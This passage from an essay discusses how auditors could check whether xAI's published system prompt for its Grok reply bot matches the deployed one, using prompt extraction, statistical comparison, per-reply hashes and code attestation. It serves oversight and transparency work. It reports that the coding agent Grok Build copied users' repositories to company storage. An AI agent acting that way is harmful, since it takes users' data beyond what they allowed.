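None of these arrangements establishes that a published prompt is the deployed one. The easiest check is to compare the published text with what the chatbot recites when asked for its instructions, but a model that can search may just return the public file. An auditor could avoid this by extracting the prompt regularly and looking for lines that appear before the company publishes them. If a new line appears in the auditor's copy on Monday and on GitHub on Wednesday, the model can't have taken it from GitHub. That would be good evidence that the line was in the deployed prompt, though it wouldn't show that the model had recited everything.

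An auditor could also send the same questions to the live product and to the API with the published prompt, then apply Kröger and Barkett's statistical test to the answers. A difference would show that something didn't match, but the cause could be the search settings, a filter, or text that xAI adds on either side. Finding no difference wouldn't prove that the prompts were the same. The test returns either "Distinct prompts detected" or "Insufficient evidence", and an auditor could get the second result when a hidden instruction concerns a subject that the questions didn't cover.

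Stronger evidence has to come from the company's servers. xAI could attach to every reply a cryptographic hash of the system prompt that produced it. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and nobody can practically construct a different text with the same hash. Anyone could then compute the hash of the public file and compare the two. However, the template's text changes with settings such as search and memory, and with details such as the user's location. xAI would have to hash the fixed parts separately and let users see the parts that it filled in for them.

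However, a server could send the hash of the public prompt while the model read another one, so somebody has to check the code that assembles the input. An independent auditor could do this inside the company by reading the code and the deployment logs. Alternatively, some processors can sign a statement identifying the exact program they are running, which outsiders can compare with source code that the company has published. In both cases, the hash must cover the final text that the model receives. In July 2025, a hash of the prompt file alone would have matched the published version even while the model was also receiving the extra lines.

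xAI has published code of this kind for another product. In July 2026, after researchers found that its coding agent, Grok Build, was copying users' repositories to the company's storage, it released the agent's source, including the part that puts together the model's input. *xAI a publié le code source de l'agent de codage IA* (2026) reports that some 844,000 lines arrived as a single upload, without the history of earlier versions. People can therefore study how Grok Build assembles its instructions now, but not how it did so a month before. The reply bot has the opposite record, a partial history of its prompt text without the code.

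Occasional inspection wouldn't be enough for the reply bot either. The restored instructions were active for about 16 hours, so an auditor who checked the live system once a week at a random hour would have had roughly a 10 percent chance of seeing them. If every reply had carried a hash of the prompt, the hash would have changed with the first reply after the update.
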